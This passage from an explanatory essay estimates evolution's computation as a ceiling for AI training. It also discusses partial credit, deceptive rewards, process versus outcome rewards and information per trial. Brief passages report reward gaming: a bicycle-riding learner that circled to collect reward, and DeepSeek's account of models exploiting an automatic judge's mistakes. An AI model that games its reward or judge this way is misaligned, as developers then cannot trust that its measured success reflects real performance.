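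However, that calculation puts all 10^21 worms into a single game of Minecraft. If each worm needed its own surroundings at Minecraft's level of detail, simulating those surroundings would take fifty million times as much computation as simulating the worm's brain, and the total would rise to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP. For an animal with a human brain, the same surroundings would add only 0.05% to the computation. The objection is therefore serious for the long period when brains were tiny, but much weaker for the short period when they were large.

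Simulating evolution in more detail makes the estimate much higher. Ahuja and Schmidt discuss a blogger who argues that a true upper bound must come from simulating evolution molecule by molecule. At one operation per atom per second, the blogger arrives at about 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think one operation per atom per second is far too few, but they also doubt that every atom in a human body mattered to the evolution of intelligence.

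Shulman and Bostrom give a better reason not to do this. They argue that the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be a close copy of nature, and that an artificial one designed to reward abstract reasoning might produce intelligence sooner. Environments for programs that prove theorems, for example, take very little computation. A good test of competence might also take far fewer operations than simulating an animal's whole life, in which case even the 10^41 for brains is too high.

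This is plausible, but it changes what is being estimated. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to find the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, but gave up because they found no principled place to stop simplifying. A smaller planet has fewer habitats and fewer mutations, and a single valley still depends on the weather outside it. They also noticed that designing a simpler world means guessing what evolution might have taken instead of measuring what it took, which removes the main reason to use evolution as a benchmark.

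In her review of Cotra's report, Jennifer Lin points out that a rerun of evolution needs a search space that contains brains. Evolution could vary a brain's wiring, the rules by which its cells influence each other, and the way it changes as the animal grows. Nobody knows how to write down a space of designs that broad. A search limited to the kinds of artificial neural network that people already build may find nothing that evolution would have found, however long it runs.

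### Energy as a check

Another way to estimate the total is by energy, because living things can't have used more energy than they received. Winfield's upper bound is all the energy photosynthesis has ever captured, about 5.7 × 10^12 exajoules. An exajoule is 10^18 joules, and humanity used 539 exajoules in 2010. For the lower bound, he multiplied the number of individuals at each stage of human ancestry by the energy each one used before reproducing.

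He gives this lower bound as about 8,000 exajoules, but multiplying the entries in his table gives about 790, a tenth of that. Using the smaller figure, evolving humans took between a year and a half and ten billion years' worth of energy at the present rate of human consumption. The range is so wide because the lower bound includes only our ancestors, while the upper bound includes all plants and plankton.

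In *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?* (2014), an article for the robotics website Robohub, Winfield argued that evolving a human-level AI would take a prohibitive amount of energy. He started from an experiment typical of his field, in which a desktop computer evolves a controller with up to about a hundred artificial neurons for a simulated robot. Testing 100 robots in each of 1,000 generations takes ten hours and about 9,000 kilojoules. He scaled this up to a creature with a human-sized brain and got 0.1 exajoules. He then multiplied by a million to allow for populations, generations, co-evolving species and failed runs, which gave 100,000 exajoules, or all the energy humanity produces in about 200 years.

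Winfield's calculation seems to count the populations and generations twice. The 9,000 kilojoules already cover 100,000 tests, so a single test uses only about 90 joules. If we multiply that by the factor in Winfield's paper, 10^10 to 10^12, and by his million tests, we get between 1 and 90 exajoules, which is at most two months of human energy use. But a million tests is surely too few for a human-level mind if a hundred-neuron robot needs a hundred thousand. Winfield called his factor very optimistic, and he cites an experiment by Auerbach and Bongard that took 100 years of processor time to evolve virtual creatures that only moved across ridged ice. His conclusion may well be right, but the 200-year estimate doesn't support it.

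Erdil's estimate turns energy into computation. He began with the energy Earth receives from the Sun, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, and applied Landauer's principle, which states the least energy that any device must spend to erase one bit of information:

minimum energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of empty space, Earth's yearly energy would be enough for 10^47 erasures. Erdil then reduced this figure for four reasons. One operation probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, real physical systems work tens of thousands of times less efficiently than the limit, most of the energy never drives evolution, and Earth's surface is a hundred times warmer than 3 kelvin. The reduced estimate was about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

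Ahuja and Schmidt started from the energy that a human brain, or a whole human body, spends on each operation, because they thought the physical limit was an unrealistic starting point. They reasoned that a human must turn energy into computation more efficiently than the average patch of sunlit ground. This gave upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the body's, both slightly below Cotra's estimate. Their best guesses are lower still, around 10^37 to 10^38 FLOP.

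Those bounds depend on more than the conversion from energy to operations. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOPS it performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. At that rate, a billion years of Erdil's energy budget would allow 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Lowering that to 6 × 10^40 requires further reductions of more than six orders of magnitude, and the bound is only as reliable as those reductions. Ahuja and Schmidt themselves warn that converting energy into operations might be a fundamental mistake. They also note that published estimates of the brain's speed range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOPS.

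An energy bound doesn't answer Sempere's objection either. The total energy on Earth limits how much computing living things did, but simulating them and their world could take more computing than that limit, just as a computer may need more energy to simulate a river than the river uses to flow.

### What if Earth was lucky?

All of these figures describe a search that succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom ask what follows if such a search usually fails. They compare two possible universes. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually produce intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces it. Observers in either universe would find that evolution had produced intelligence on their own planet, a bias called an *observation selection effect*.

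If Earth was lucky, then rerunning its history with the same amount of computation would probably not produce intelligence. The estimate should then include the computation on all the planets where intelligence didn't evolve, and it could exceed 10^41 FLOP by any number of orders of magnitude. This also weakens Baum's conclusion that evolution can't have relied on brute force, because he counted only the creatures on Earth.

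How much to worry about this depends on an unsettled question in philosophy, which Shulman and Bostrom introduce with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. If you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms, how likely is it that the coin landed heads?

According to the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails. So if you find yourself in one of those rooms, you should be almost certain of heads, with a probability of 100/101. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence for the hypothesis with more people. This makes tails a hundred times more likely before you look at your room number,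 so the two effects cancel and heads and tails are equally likely.

Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption removes the worry. A universe in which intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more observers like us, so we should think we live in one. Shulman and Bostrom are uncomfortable with how strong this reasoning is. Even if all other evidence favoured a universe where intelligence is very hard to evolve by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is not that hard. They should also be certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, provided they initially gave the idea any chance.

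Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence about how hard it was. But selection effects guarantee only that intelligence evolved in our own line, so abilities that also evolved in other lines are evidence about how hard those abilities were to evolve. Octopuses remember, use tools and communicate visually, and their last common ancestor with humans was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. So the steps from a worm's nervous system to an octopus's or a crow's probably did not need extraordinary luck.

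Luck could still have played a part at several points. Shulman's slides list three alternatives: human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, the last stretch from crow or chimpanzee to human is very hard, or the common ancestor happened to have a brain that was unusually easy to extend. The third has a precedent in eyes, which evolved many times but all use the same family of light-sensitive proteins, inherited from a shared ancestor. Nervous systems have a single ancient origin, so we can't tell from the evolutionary record how hard they were to evolve. The absence of a second human-level species doesn't prove that the last stretch is hard, because humans have taken over the niche and driven many competitors extinct.

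Erdil estimated the size of the correction using a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which a civilisation that spreads through space arises on about one planet in 10^20, after roughly six very unlikely steps. He concluded that the correction was within six orders of magnitude, rather than a factor of 10^20, because one long search is much more likely to succeed than many short ones. If *n* unlikely steps must happen in sequence, the chance of completing them all in a time *T* is roughly proportional to *T*^*n*, as long as that chance is small. With six steps, a search that runs 2,000 times longer is about 6 × 10^19 times more likely to succeed.

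Erdil also gave a reason for making no correction at all. If the hard steps were evenly spaced, the last one would have happened about 300 million years ago, but he thinks the abilities specific to general intelligence appeared within the last ten million years. The late appearance of these abilities would help an engineer who could start with something like an early ape's brain. A machine that starts from nothing would also have to get through the earlier steps, including any that happened on Earth only by luck.

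### Evolution as an upper bound

Despite these doubts, many people have used evolution's computation as an upper bound on the computation needed, reasoning that this much should be enough. Cotra put about a 10 per cent probability on needing more than her evolution anchor, given the algorithms of 2020. She could imagine defending 25 per cent, but not 50. She believed there were fairly simple ways to improve on evolution, but she left the anchor unchanged, which she called an "easy fudge", because she might have missed other computation. For the smallest early animals, for example, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

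The forecast based on Cotra's anchors put transformative AI around the 2050s. By 2026, most people who follow the subject thought that was too late. Alexander argues that Cotra was right to expect progress to come mainly from more computation, and that her main error was expecting algorithms to become only about 30 per cent more efficient each year, while Epoch's later figure was 200 per cent. The evolution anchor doesn't trouble him, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and dropping them hardly changes the date.

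Critics replied that two bad estimates don't become good ones because their errors cancel, and that estimating the computation needed for human intelligence by counting worms should have made everyone suspicious of the rest of the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier that the computation evolution used has no useful connection with the computation an AI needs, since new kinds of algorithm could change the requirement completely. Alexander answers that no such change has happened yet. His critics think that models which spend more computation on reasoning before they answer come close to such a change.

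This dispute matters little for evolution as a ceiling. No one has trained anything with even a trillionth of 10^41 FLOP, so the speed of recent progress and the error in the date don't show whether 10^41 would be enough. Rapid progress does suggest that the ceiling is far above what AI needs when it can learn from human knowledge. Sempere accepts that a true rerun of evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as humans, which makes the ceiling a strong argument even for people who distrust every other estimate. But the estimate leaves out the compute needed to simulate the environment, which weakens this argument. He still recommends that most readers change their minds only slightly, by between 0.1 and 10 per cent. Marius Hobbhahn would give the evolution anchor a weight of 3 per cent instead of Cotra's 10, for the opposite reason: he thinks evolutionary algorithms search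 inefficiently.

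## How credit for partial success shortens the search

Even 10^40 creatures would have been far too few for blind guessing to produce a brain, so evolution must have kept partial successes and added to them. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) uses a safe to show how much work this can save. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, which makes 100^10 combinations. A burglar who can only try a combination and pull the handle will need to try half of them on average, or 50 billion billion. At one per second, that takes about 1.6 trillion years. But if the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can set the dials one after another. Each dial takes about 50 tries, so he needs about 500 tries and opens the safe in just over eight minutes.

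The clicks change how the difficulties of the dials combine. If a task has *n* parts, and each part takes about *D* trials on its own, the totals are roughly:

pass or fail for the whole task: *D*^*n* trials

separate credit for each part: *n* × *D* trials

The search for a program that combined three trivial tasks took about 860,000 years when the learner found out only whether the whole program passed. If the tester also reports which tasks a program performs, and the learner keeps the instructions that perform them, the search takes 3 × 300,000 = 900,000 trials, or 15 minutes at the same speed. A fourth task would add five minutes.

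Credit for partial success shortens the search only if the learner can tell that one part is right while the others are still wrong, and can work on the others without spoiling that part. A safe meets both conditions, but a program may not meet the second, because a new instruction can erase what an earlier one computed.

Simon's story of two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, is about the second condition. Both build watches of 1,000 parts, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he only ever loses the unit in his hands. If the phone interrupts one addition in a hundred, Simon estimated, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, because Tempus has to add 2.3 million parts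 for each finished watch and Hora about 1,200. (Simon counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, but most of them succeed and use ten.)

The saving is much smaller than with the safe because neither watchmaker has to discover where the parts go. Simon thought the watchmaker example gives a very conservative estimate of how much evolution saves, and that the safe example might greatly overestimate it.

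### Searching for all the parts at once

A population doesn't have to finish improving one gene before it starts on the next. Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, calculated how long a search takes when it works on every part at the same time. In their model, the learner has to find a word of *L* letters from an alphabet of *K* letters. In each round it guesses every letter that is still wrong, finds out which guesses are right, and keeps those. A short derivation gives the main result:

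1. A random guess at a letter is wrong with probability 1 − 1/*K*, so the letter is still wrong after *r* rounds with probability (1 − 1/*K*)^*r*.
2. After *r* rounds, the average number of wrong letters is therefore *L* × (1 − 1/*K*)^*r*.
3. This number falls to one when *r* = log *L* / log(*K*/(*K* − 1)).

Wilf and Ewens considered a word of 20,000 letters, drawn from an alphabet of 40. There are about 10^32,041 such words (they print 10^34,040, which seems to be a slip), so a blind search is hopeless. With credit for each correct letter, the formula gives about 390 rounds. Their more exact version, which allows for the time needed to get the last few letters right, gives about 414. Doubling the word's length would add only 27 rounds.

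The logarithm applies to the number of sequential rounds, but the individual guesses still add up across letters. Each of the 20,000 letters takes 40 guesses on average, so the whole word takes 800,000.

Wilf and Ewens based the numbers in this example on biology. For a genome of 20,000 genes, they estimated that a population with a million births a year produces about 250 new mutations per gene each year. They guessed that one mutation in 10,000 is an improvement, so each gene gets an improvement about once in 40 years. If one round is one year, the model replaces every gene in the genome in about four centuries, which is unrealistically fast. They acknowledge that many good mutations die out by chance. The model also leaves out the many generations that a successful mutation takes to spread through a population.

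A more serious objection is that real fitness functions don't score each letter separately. An animal lives or dies as a whole, and whether a version of one gene is an improvement often depends on which versions of other genes the animal has. Wilf and Ewens assume that the best letter in each place is the same whatever the other letters are. Their theorem refutes the claim that a search by mutation and selection must take *K*^*L* trials, but we can't use it to determine how many trials evolution needed.

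Richard Dawkins's "weasel" program, from *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), is a popular version of the same idea and has the same flaw. It starts with 28 random characters, makes copies with occasional errors, keeps the copy that most resembles the line "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", and repeats. There are about 10^40 strings of that length, but the run Dawkins printed reached the line in 43 generations. The program could score the copies only because it already contained the line. Dawkins warned that this was misleading, since evolution has no distant target.

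This flaw is a practical problem because anyone who could write a test that confirmed each instruction of an intelligent program would already have the program. Partial credit helps a machine learn from nothing only if someone can work out how to give it without knowing the solution.

### An experiment with and without partial credit

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reported an experiment that scored programs only on what they did, regardless of how they did it. The experiment used Avida, a software platform in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each population started with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, drawn from 26 possible ones. Fifteen of the 50 made the program copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing. A program that performed certain logical operations on 32-bit strings ran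 faster as a reward, and so left more copies.

The hardest operation, called EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction among the 26 is NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus instructions to move the intermediate results around. The shortest program for it that the researchers could write had 19 instructions, and a random string of 19 instructions matches that program about once in 8 × 10^26 tries. Many other programs also perform EQU, so the true share of programs that work is higher, but nobody knows by how much.

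The researchers varied which operations earned a reward. Harder operations earned larger rewards, from a doubling of speed for the simplest to a 32-fold increase for EQU.

| Operations that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler operations | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler operations | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row tested an average of 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million for those in the first row. Together, the fifty populations in the last row tested more than a billion programs without finding EQU, so a lack of trials does not explain their failure.

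The middle row combines results from 36 sets of rewards, each leaving out one or two of the simpler operations, with ten populations per set. Under every set, at least one population succeeded, so no particular reward was essential. A designer giving partial credit may therefore not need to know the right sequence of steps in advance, as long as enough steps are rewarded.

Lenski and colleagues also traced every mutation on the way to EQU in one population. The first program that performed EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them would have destroyed the ability. The program also needed 22 of those 35 for simpler operations. The final mutation changed only one instruction, which was enough because earlier rewards for simpler operations had preserved most of the other instructions EQU needed.

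Fitness sometimes fell before EQU appeared. The mutation just before the final one destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the successful program, it could no longer perform EQU. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a harmful mutation in the step before EQU appeared. A search that accepted only improvements would have missed those three routes, although it might have found others.

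In *Evolution*, their commentary on the experiment, Barton and Zuidema (2003) explain why Avida makes such detours unusually easy. If a first mutation lowers fitness by a fraction *s*, it survives for about 1/*s* generations, and a second mutation has to rescue it in that time. Such pairs arise at a rate of about *µ*₁*µ*₂/*s*, where *µ*₁ and *µ*₂ are the rates of the two mutations, while single improvements arise at a rate of about *µ*₁. Avida miscopies each instruction with probability 0.0025, so if the first mutation halves fitness, pairs are about 200 times rarer than single improvements. With a mutation rate of one in 100 million, roughly the human rate for each letter of DNA, they would be 50 million times rarer.

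Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had made success more likely by choosing a complex function that could be built from useful simpler ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, and that EQU never evolved without rewards for simpler functions. Their reply is a good defense of Darwin's explanation but a less satisfying answer to how much trial and error it takes to learn from nothing, because the researchers knew that EQU could be built out of NANDs and set the rewards accordingly. Even with those rewards, more than half the populations failed in the time allowed, which was nearly 16,000 generations of the original program. The experiment also had only one target, so we can't use it to estimate how quickly the amount of trial and error grows as functions become more complex.

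### When selection has nothing to follow

Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues studied how the time evolution needs grows with the length *L* of the gene that has to change (*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, 2014). They distinguished polynomial time, which grows like *L*² or another fixed power of *L*, from exponential time, which grows like 2^*L*. Doubling the length from 100 to 200 multiplies *L*² by four and 2^*L* by about 10^30.

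*The time scale of evolutionary innovation* assumes that the sequences that perform a new function cluster around one ideal sequence. Outside the cluster, the fitness landscape is flat, so mutations accumulate at random. The supplement, *Detailed proofs for “The time scale of evolutionary innovation”*, starts with strings of bits. If ten bits of a 100-bit string are wrong, a random flip is nine times as likely to spoil a correct bit as to fix a wrong one. The string therefore drifts away from the ideal until about half its bits are wrong.

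If the cluster is too small to include strings with nearly half their bits wrong, the average search time is exponential. For DNA, which has four letters, the threshold is three-quarters, because a random sequence matches the ideal in a quarter of its places. The average time isn't polynomial even when the search starts only a few steps outside the cluster. Running many independent searches from far away doesn't help either, unless their number grows exponentially. Chatterjee and colleagues add that recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, can save at most a factor proportional to *L*.

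These results depend heavily on the flat landscape. Chatterjee and colleagues justified it partly by arguing that every hill with a peak lower than the target only traps a population, and so can be flattened. But low hills can also help a population reach the target. When Lenski and colleagues flattened the lower hills in much the same way, by rewarding only EQU, the number of successful populations fell from 23 to none.

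In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, the biologist Claus Wilke (2014) objects that a mathematician can get any search time, from logarithmic to exponential, by choosing a suitable landscape. Wilf and Ewens got a fast search from a smooth hill with one peak, and Chatterjee and colleagues got a slow one from extended flat valleys. Wilke thinks only evidence about real organisms can settle which landscape is more realistic. He cites an experiment in which bacteria evolved a new ability, and an estimate that, since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, 18 human genes have arisen from DNA that did not code for proteins. His examples show that evolution can reach some new functions from existing genomes, but not what fraction of useful functions it can reach this way.

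Chatterjee and colleagues proposed a *regeneration process* that lets the search finish in polynomial time even when partial success earns no credit. Copying errors such as gene duplication keep producing new starting sequences that are only a few mutations away from the target. Most searches from these sequences drift away from the target, but new ones keep starting until one succeeds.

Suppose the starting sequence has 1,000 letters, about the length of a bacterial gene, and three of them are wrong. Each letter can change to any of three others, so there are 3,000 possible single-letter mutations, and three of them correct an error. The next mutation therefore has a 3/3,000 chance of correcting one. The following two mutations must also correct errors, with probabilities of 2/3,000 and 1/3,000. All three succeed about once in 4.5 billion attempts. A large population of bacteria could make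 that many attempts, whereas there are about 10^602 possible sequences of 1,000 letters. If *k* letters are wrong in a sequence of length *L*, the number of attempts grows like *L*^*k*, which is polynomial in *L* as long as *k* stays fixed.

Wilke calls this tautological, because it assumes that the target lies close to where the new sequences keep appearing. He is right that it doesn't explain why the target should be so close, but it does explain why the starting point has to be available repeatedly, since a single attempt from three mutations away will almost certainly miss the target. Starting repeatedly from near the target also works in machine learning. In 2018, Tim Salimans and Richard Chen at OpenAI trained a program to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* by starting it over and over near the end of a recorded human game. Once it could finish from there, they moved the starting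 point back a little. If each of *n* stretches of the game takes *D* tries, this method needs about *n* × *D* tries instead of *D*^*n*, even though the only reward is the score in the game.

### Which functions can selection reach?

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a theory of *evolvability* in 2006 to determine which functions selection can reach in feasible time. In the theory, an organism is a rule that turns a list of yes-or-no conditions into a response, and its fitness is how often its response matches an ideal rule's. In each generation, selection compares a limited number of mutants on a limited number of experiences. If any mutants do measurably better than the parent, selection picks one of them. Otherwise it picks a mutant that does about as well as the parent. A class of functions is *evolvable* if this process has a high probability of getting close to any ideal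 rule in the class, with the numbers of generations, mutants and experiences all growing only polynomially with the number of conditions.

Suppose the ideal response is "yes" only when three conditions all hold, and each condition holds half the time. A rule that checks just one condition agrees with the ideal in 5 cases out of 8, a rule that checks two agrees in 7, and the full rule agrees in all 8. Each correct addition therefore raises the score. Valiant proved that short rules of this kind are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally likely.

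Partial credit doesn't help in finding a parity rule, which outputs "yes" when an odd number of the conditions in some chosen set hold. If all combinations of conditions are equally likely, any two different parity rules agree exactly half the time, so a rule that is wrong about one condition scores the same as a rule that is wrong about all of them. With 50 conditions there are about 10^15 parity rules, and all the wrong ones get the same score, so parity is not evolvable.

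Yet parity is easy to learn if the learner sees the correct answer for each separate combination. The learner can write each combination and its answer as an equation, and slightly more than 50 random examples are usually enough to solve for the rule. So whether a search is feasible depends on the feedback as well as the function.

### When partial credit points the wrong way

Partial credit can also be worse than none. Bremermann's two switches were a small example of a *deceptive* reward, which leads a search away from the goal. Suppose instead there are twenty switches, and the score is the number of switches that are off, except that turning all twenty on scores 21. A search that improves its score one switch at a time will almost always turn everything off and get stuck at 20 points, while blind guessing would find the best setting after about a million tries.

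Mazes have the same problem, because the spot closest to the exit may be at the end of a dead end. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze. When they rewarded closeness to the exit, the robots usually got stuck in dead ends. The robots reached the exit much more often when Lehman and Stanley rewarded them for ending up in places where earlier robots had not been. This works in a small maze because the number of places to go is limited, but a very large search space may contain endless new behaviours that never lead to a solution.

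A reward can also be deceptive when it credits progress but doesn't penalize losing it. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for moving closer. It learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded on the half of the circle that approached the goal and not penalized on the other half.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the following year that a particular kind of step reward avoids this. The designer gives every situation a number, Φ, that estimates how promising it is, and rewards each step with the change:

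step reward = Φ(after) − Φ(before)

If future rewards count as much as present ones, the step rewards over a whole journey add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), because everything in between cancels, so a journey that returns to its start earns nothing. (If the learner discounts future rewards, Φ(after) has to be discounted by the same factor.) Adding these rewards never changes which behaviour is best overall, but it can mislead a learner that has not found the best behaviour yet. If Φ is closeness to the exit of a maze, the step rewards will draw a short-sighted learner into a blind alley that ends near the exit.

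Even rewarding programs for being short can have the same effect. Lee Spector, who develops methods for evolving programs, warns against it in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution’s Speed*. The search may discard code that looks useless but that later generations could have used, and then get stuck. He and his colleagues had more success when they shortened programs after the search, sometimes to a quarter of their original length. The shortened programs did better on new data.

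### Rewarding the steps of a language model's reasoning

Language models can also be trained by rewarding either the parts of a solution or only the whole. When a model works through a math problem by writing out its reasoning, an *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is right, while a *process reward* scores each step.

Process rewards shorten the search more when the model is weaker. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each of which must be right. A model that gets each step right half the time will produce a complete solution once in 1,024 attempts, or 10,240 steps. With a reliable check after every step, it would need only about 20 steps. If the model gets each step right nine times in ten, about one attempt in three succeeds without any checks, and checking reduces the work from 29 steps to 11. But for a solution of 100 steps, even this better model would succeed only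 once in about 38,000 attempts without checks. Outcome rewards should therefore be good enough for a capable model on problems of moderate length, and become inadequate as the problems get longer.

Early comparisons had mixed results. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that feedback on steps and feedback on final answers led to similar rates of correct final answers on school mathematics problems, but feedback on steps helped the model avoid faulty reasoning. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one judge on human ratings of each step and another on final answers. The judge trained on steps was better at picking correct solutions to harder problems. The experiment tested how well the judges chose among finished solutions, not how well a model would learn from their scores.

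The most influential result against process rewards came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek relied mainly on automatic checks of final answers in mathematics and code, and listed process rewards among its unsuccessful attempts. It explained that steps in general reasoning are hard to define, that it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and that a model trained against an automatic judge learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is another case of deceptive rewards.

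In the same year, Ganqu Cui and colleagues found process rewards useful. Their method, PRIME, avoids rating steps by hand by scoring small pieces of a solution with a second model trained only on final results. The researchers kept retraining this scoring model as the main model changed, to make it harder to exploit, and reported that the main model learned faster and did better than with outcome rewards alone. DeepSeek's failure therefore suggests that step rewards are easy to get wrong, but it isn't good evidence that they can't work.

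Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie also proved in 2025 that learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from steps, provided that the data cover good behaviour well enough. This is consistent with the exponential saving from clicks on the safe, because a burglar who turns the dials at random has almost no chance of including the right combination in his data, and so doesn't meet the condition. A language model that has already learned from human text often meets it.

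When a model almost never succeeds, trainers can start with easier problems and work up, as Minsky recommended. In DeepSeek's method, the model attempts each problem several times, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average and weakens those that score below it. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the outcome. Sixteen attempts will almost always all fail on a problem that the model solves once in 300,000 tries, but they will all fail only about once in a hundred times on a problem that it solves once in four tries. DAPO, a 2025 training method from researchers at ByteDance and their collaborators, therefore replaces problems that the model always or never solves with others. The researchers found that the model reached the same accuracy in fewer training steps.

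## How much one trial can teach

Newell doubted that a program could learn chess from "win, lose, or draw" because those results carry so little information. A model faces the same shortage when all its attempts at a problem fail. Shannon's information theory measures information in bits. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A chess game has three possible results, so its result conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, however many moves the players made.

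### What a pass or a fail conveys

A pass-or-fail result conveys at most one bit, and usually much less, because a result that the learner could have predicted tells it little. If the learner succeeds with probability *p*, the average information per trial is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

If a trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, a success conveys about 10 bits and a failure about 0.0014. Since nearly every trial fails, the average is only 0.011 bits per trial. A teacher who supplies the correct answer conveys −log₂ *p* bits every time, where *p* is the probability the learner had given to that answer.

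| Chance of being right | Pass or fail, average bits | Correct answer supplied, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 20 |

Language models get the second kind of feedback when they learn to predict text. They process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each prediction is checked against the actual next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an untrained model that gives every token the same probability receives almost 17 bits per token. A trained model that gave the actual token a probability of one in eight receives 3 bits. At that rate, a passage of 1,000 tokens supplies about 3,000 bits, while a pass-or-fail grade on a passage the model wrote itself supplies at most one bit.

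The baker with a million recipes needs about 20 bits to identify the good one. Twenty yes-or-no answers would be enough if each ruled out half the remaining recipes. But each loaf tests only one recipe, so a failure on the first loaf rules out just one in a million, and that loaf gives her about 0.00002 bits on average. The taster who marks all six settings gives her 2.8 bits with the first loaf, about 130,000 times as much. The baker learns so little more because she can nearly always guess the answer in advance than because each answer is only a yes or a no.

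By this measure, Newell's doubt looks too pessimistic. Suppose a chess program has 1,000 settings, and each takes ten bits to specify. At 1.6 bits a game, it needs at least 6,300 games, which a computer can play quickly. But the program could reach that minimum only if it extracted every bit from each game and had already solved credit assignment.

Newell's remedy was to learn more from each game. Minsky quotes him as saying that each of the opponent's replies also tests the program's prediction of that reply. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could learn at every move, without waiting for the game to end. It scored the position directly, scored it again by looking several moves ahead, and used the difference to correct its scoring rule. Minsky also imagined a machine with a separate part that predicts the results of the machine's actions and is reinforced when its predictions come true, so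 that it could learn even without feedback from the trainer.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the best test of Newell's doubt. It learned chess from the rules and from the results of about 44 million games against itself. Those results conveyed at most 70 million bits. But AlphaZero also searched ahead in every position and trained its network to choose the moves that came out best in the search. It therefore overcame the shortage of information much as Newell recommended, by using computation to turn the known rules into a correction for every move.

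### What selection conveys

Selection has a similar limit. Choosing the best of *k* candidates has only *k* possible outcomes, so the choice conveys at most log₂ *k* bits. That is one bit for the best of two and about ten bits for the best of 1,000. But testing 1,000 candidates takes 1,000 trials, so each trial yields at most about 0.01 bits, compared with half a bit when choosing between two.

*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* applies this to animals. If two parents have 16 children and only two of them reproduce, selection removes seven-eighths of the possibilities, which amounts to 3 bits. The essay calls this the speed limit on evolution. That is right for one family, but a population contains many, and how far their bits add up depends on whether the animals mix their genes.

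The physicist David MacKay worked this out in a simple model, which he included in his 2003 textbook on information theory. Each individual has *G* genes, which are either good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good ones. Half the genes are good at the start. In every generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives.

If new variety comes only from mutation, the population gains at most about one good gene per generation. Two good mutations that appear in different individuals can't come together, so the descendants of one have to displace the descendants of the other. With sexual recombination, the gain is much larger:

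1. When parents' genes are thoroughly shuffled, the number of good genes varies between individuals with a standard deviation of about √*G*/2.
2. The better half of a bell curve lies on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean.
3. Each generation therefore gains about 0.4 × √*G* good genes. The exact figure in MacKay's model is nearer 0.3 × √*G*, because one round of mating doesn't fully restore the variety that selection removed.

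With 10,000 genes, the sexual population gains about 30 good genes in a generation and gets all 10,000 right in about 250 generations, an average of 40 bits per generation. The population without sex has 5,000 bad genes to replace and needs at least about 5,000 generations.

Forty bits may seem to break the rule that keeping the better half conveys one bit. It doesn't, because the rule applies to each survivor separately. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a general version:

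information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*.

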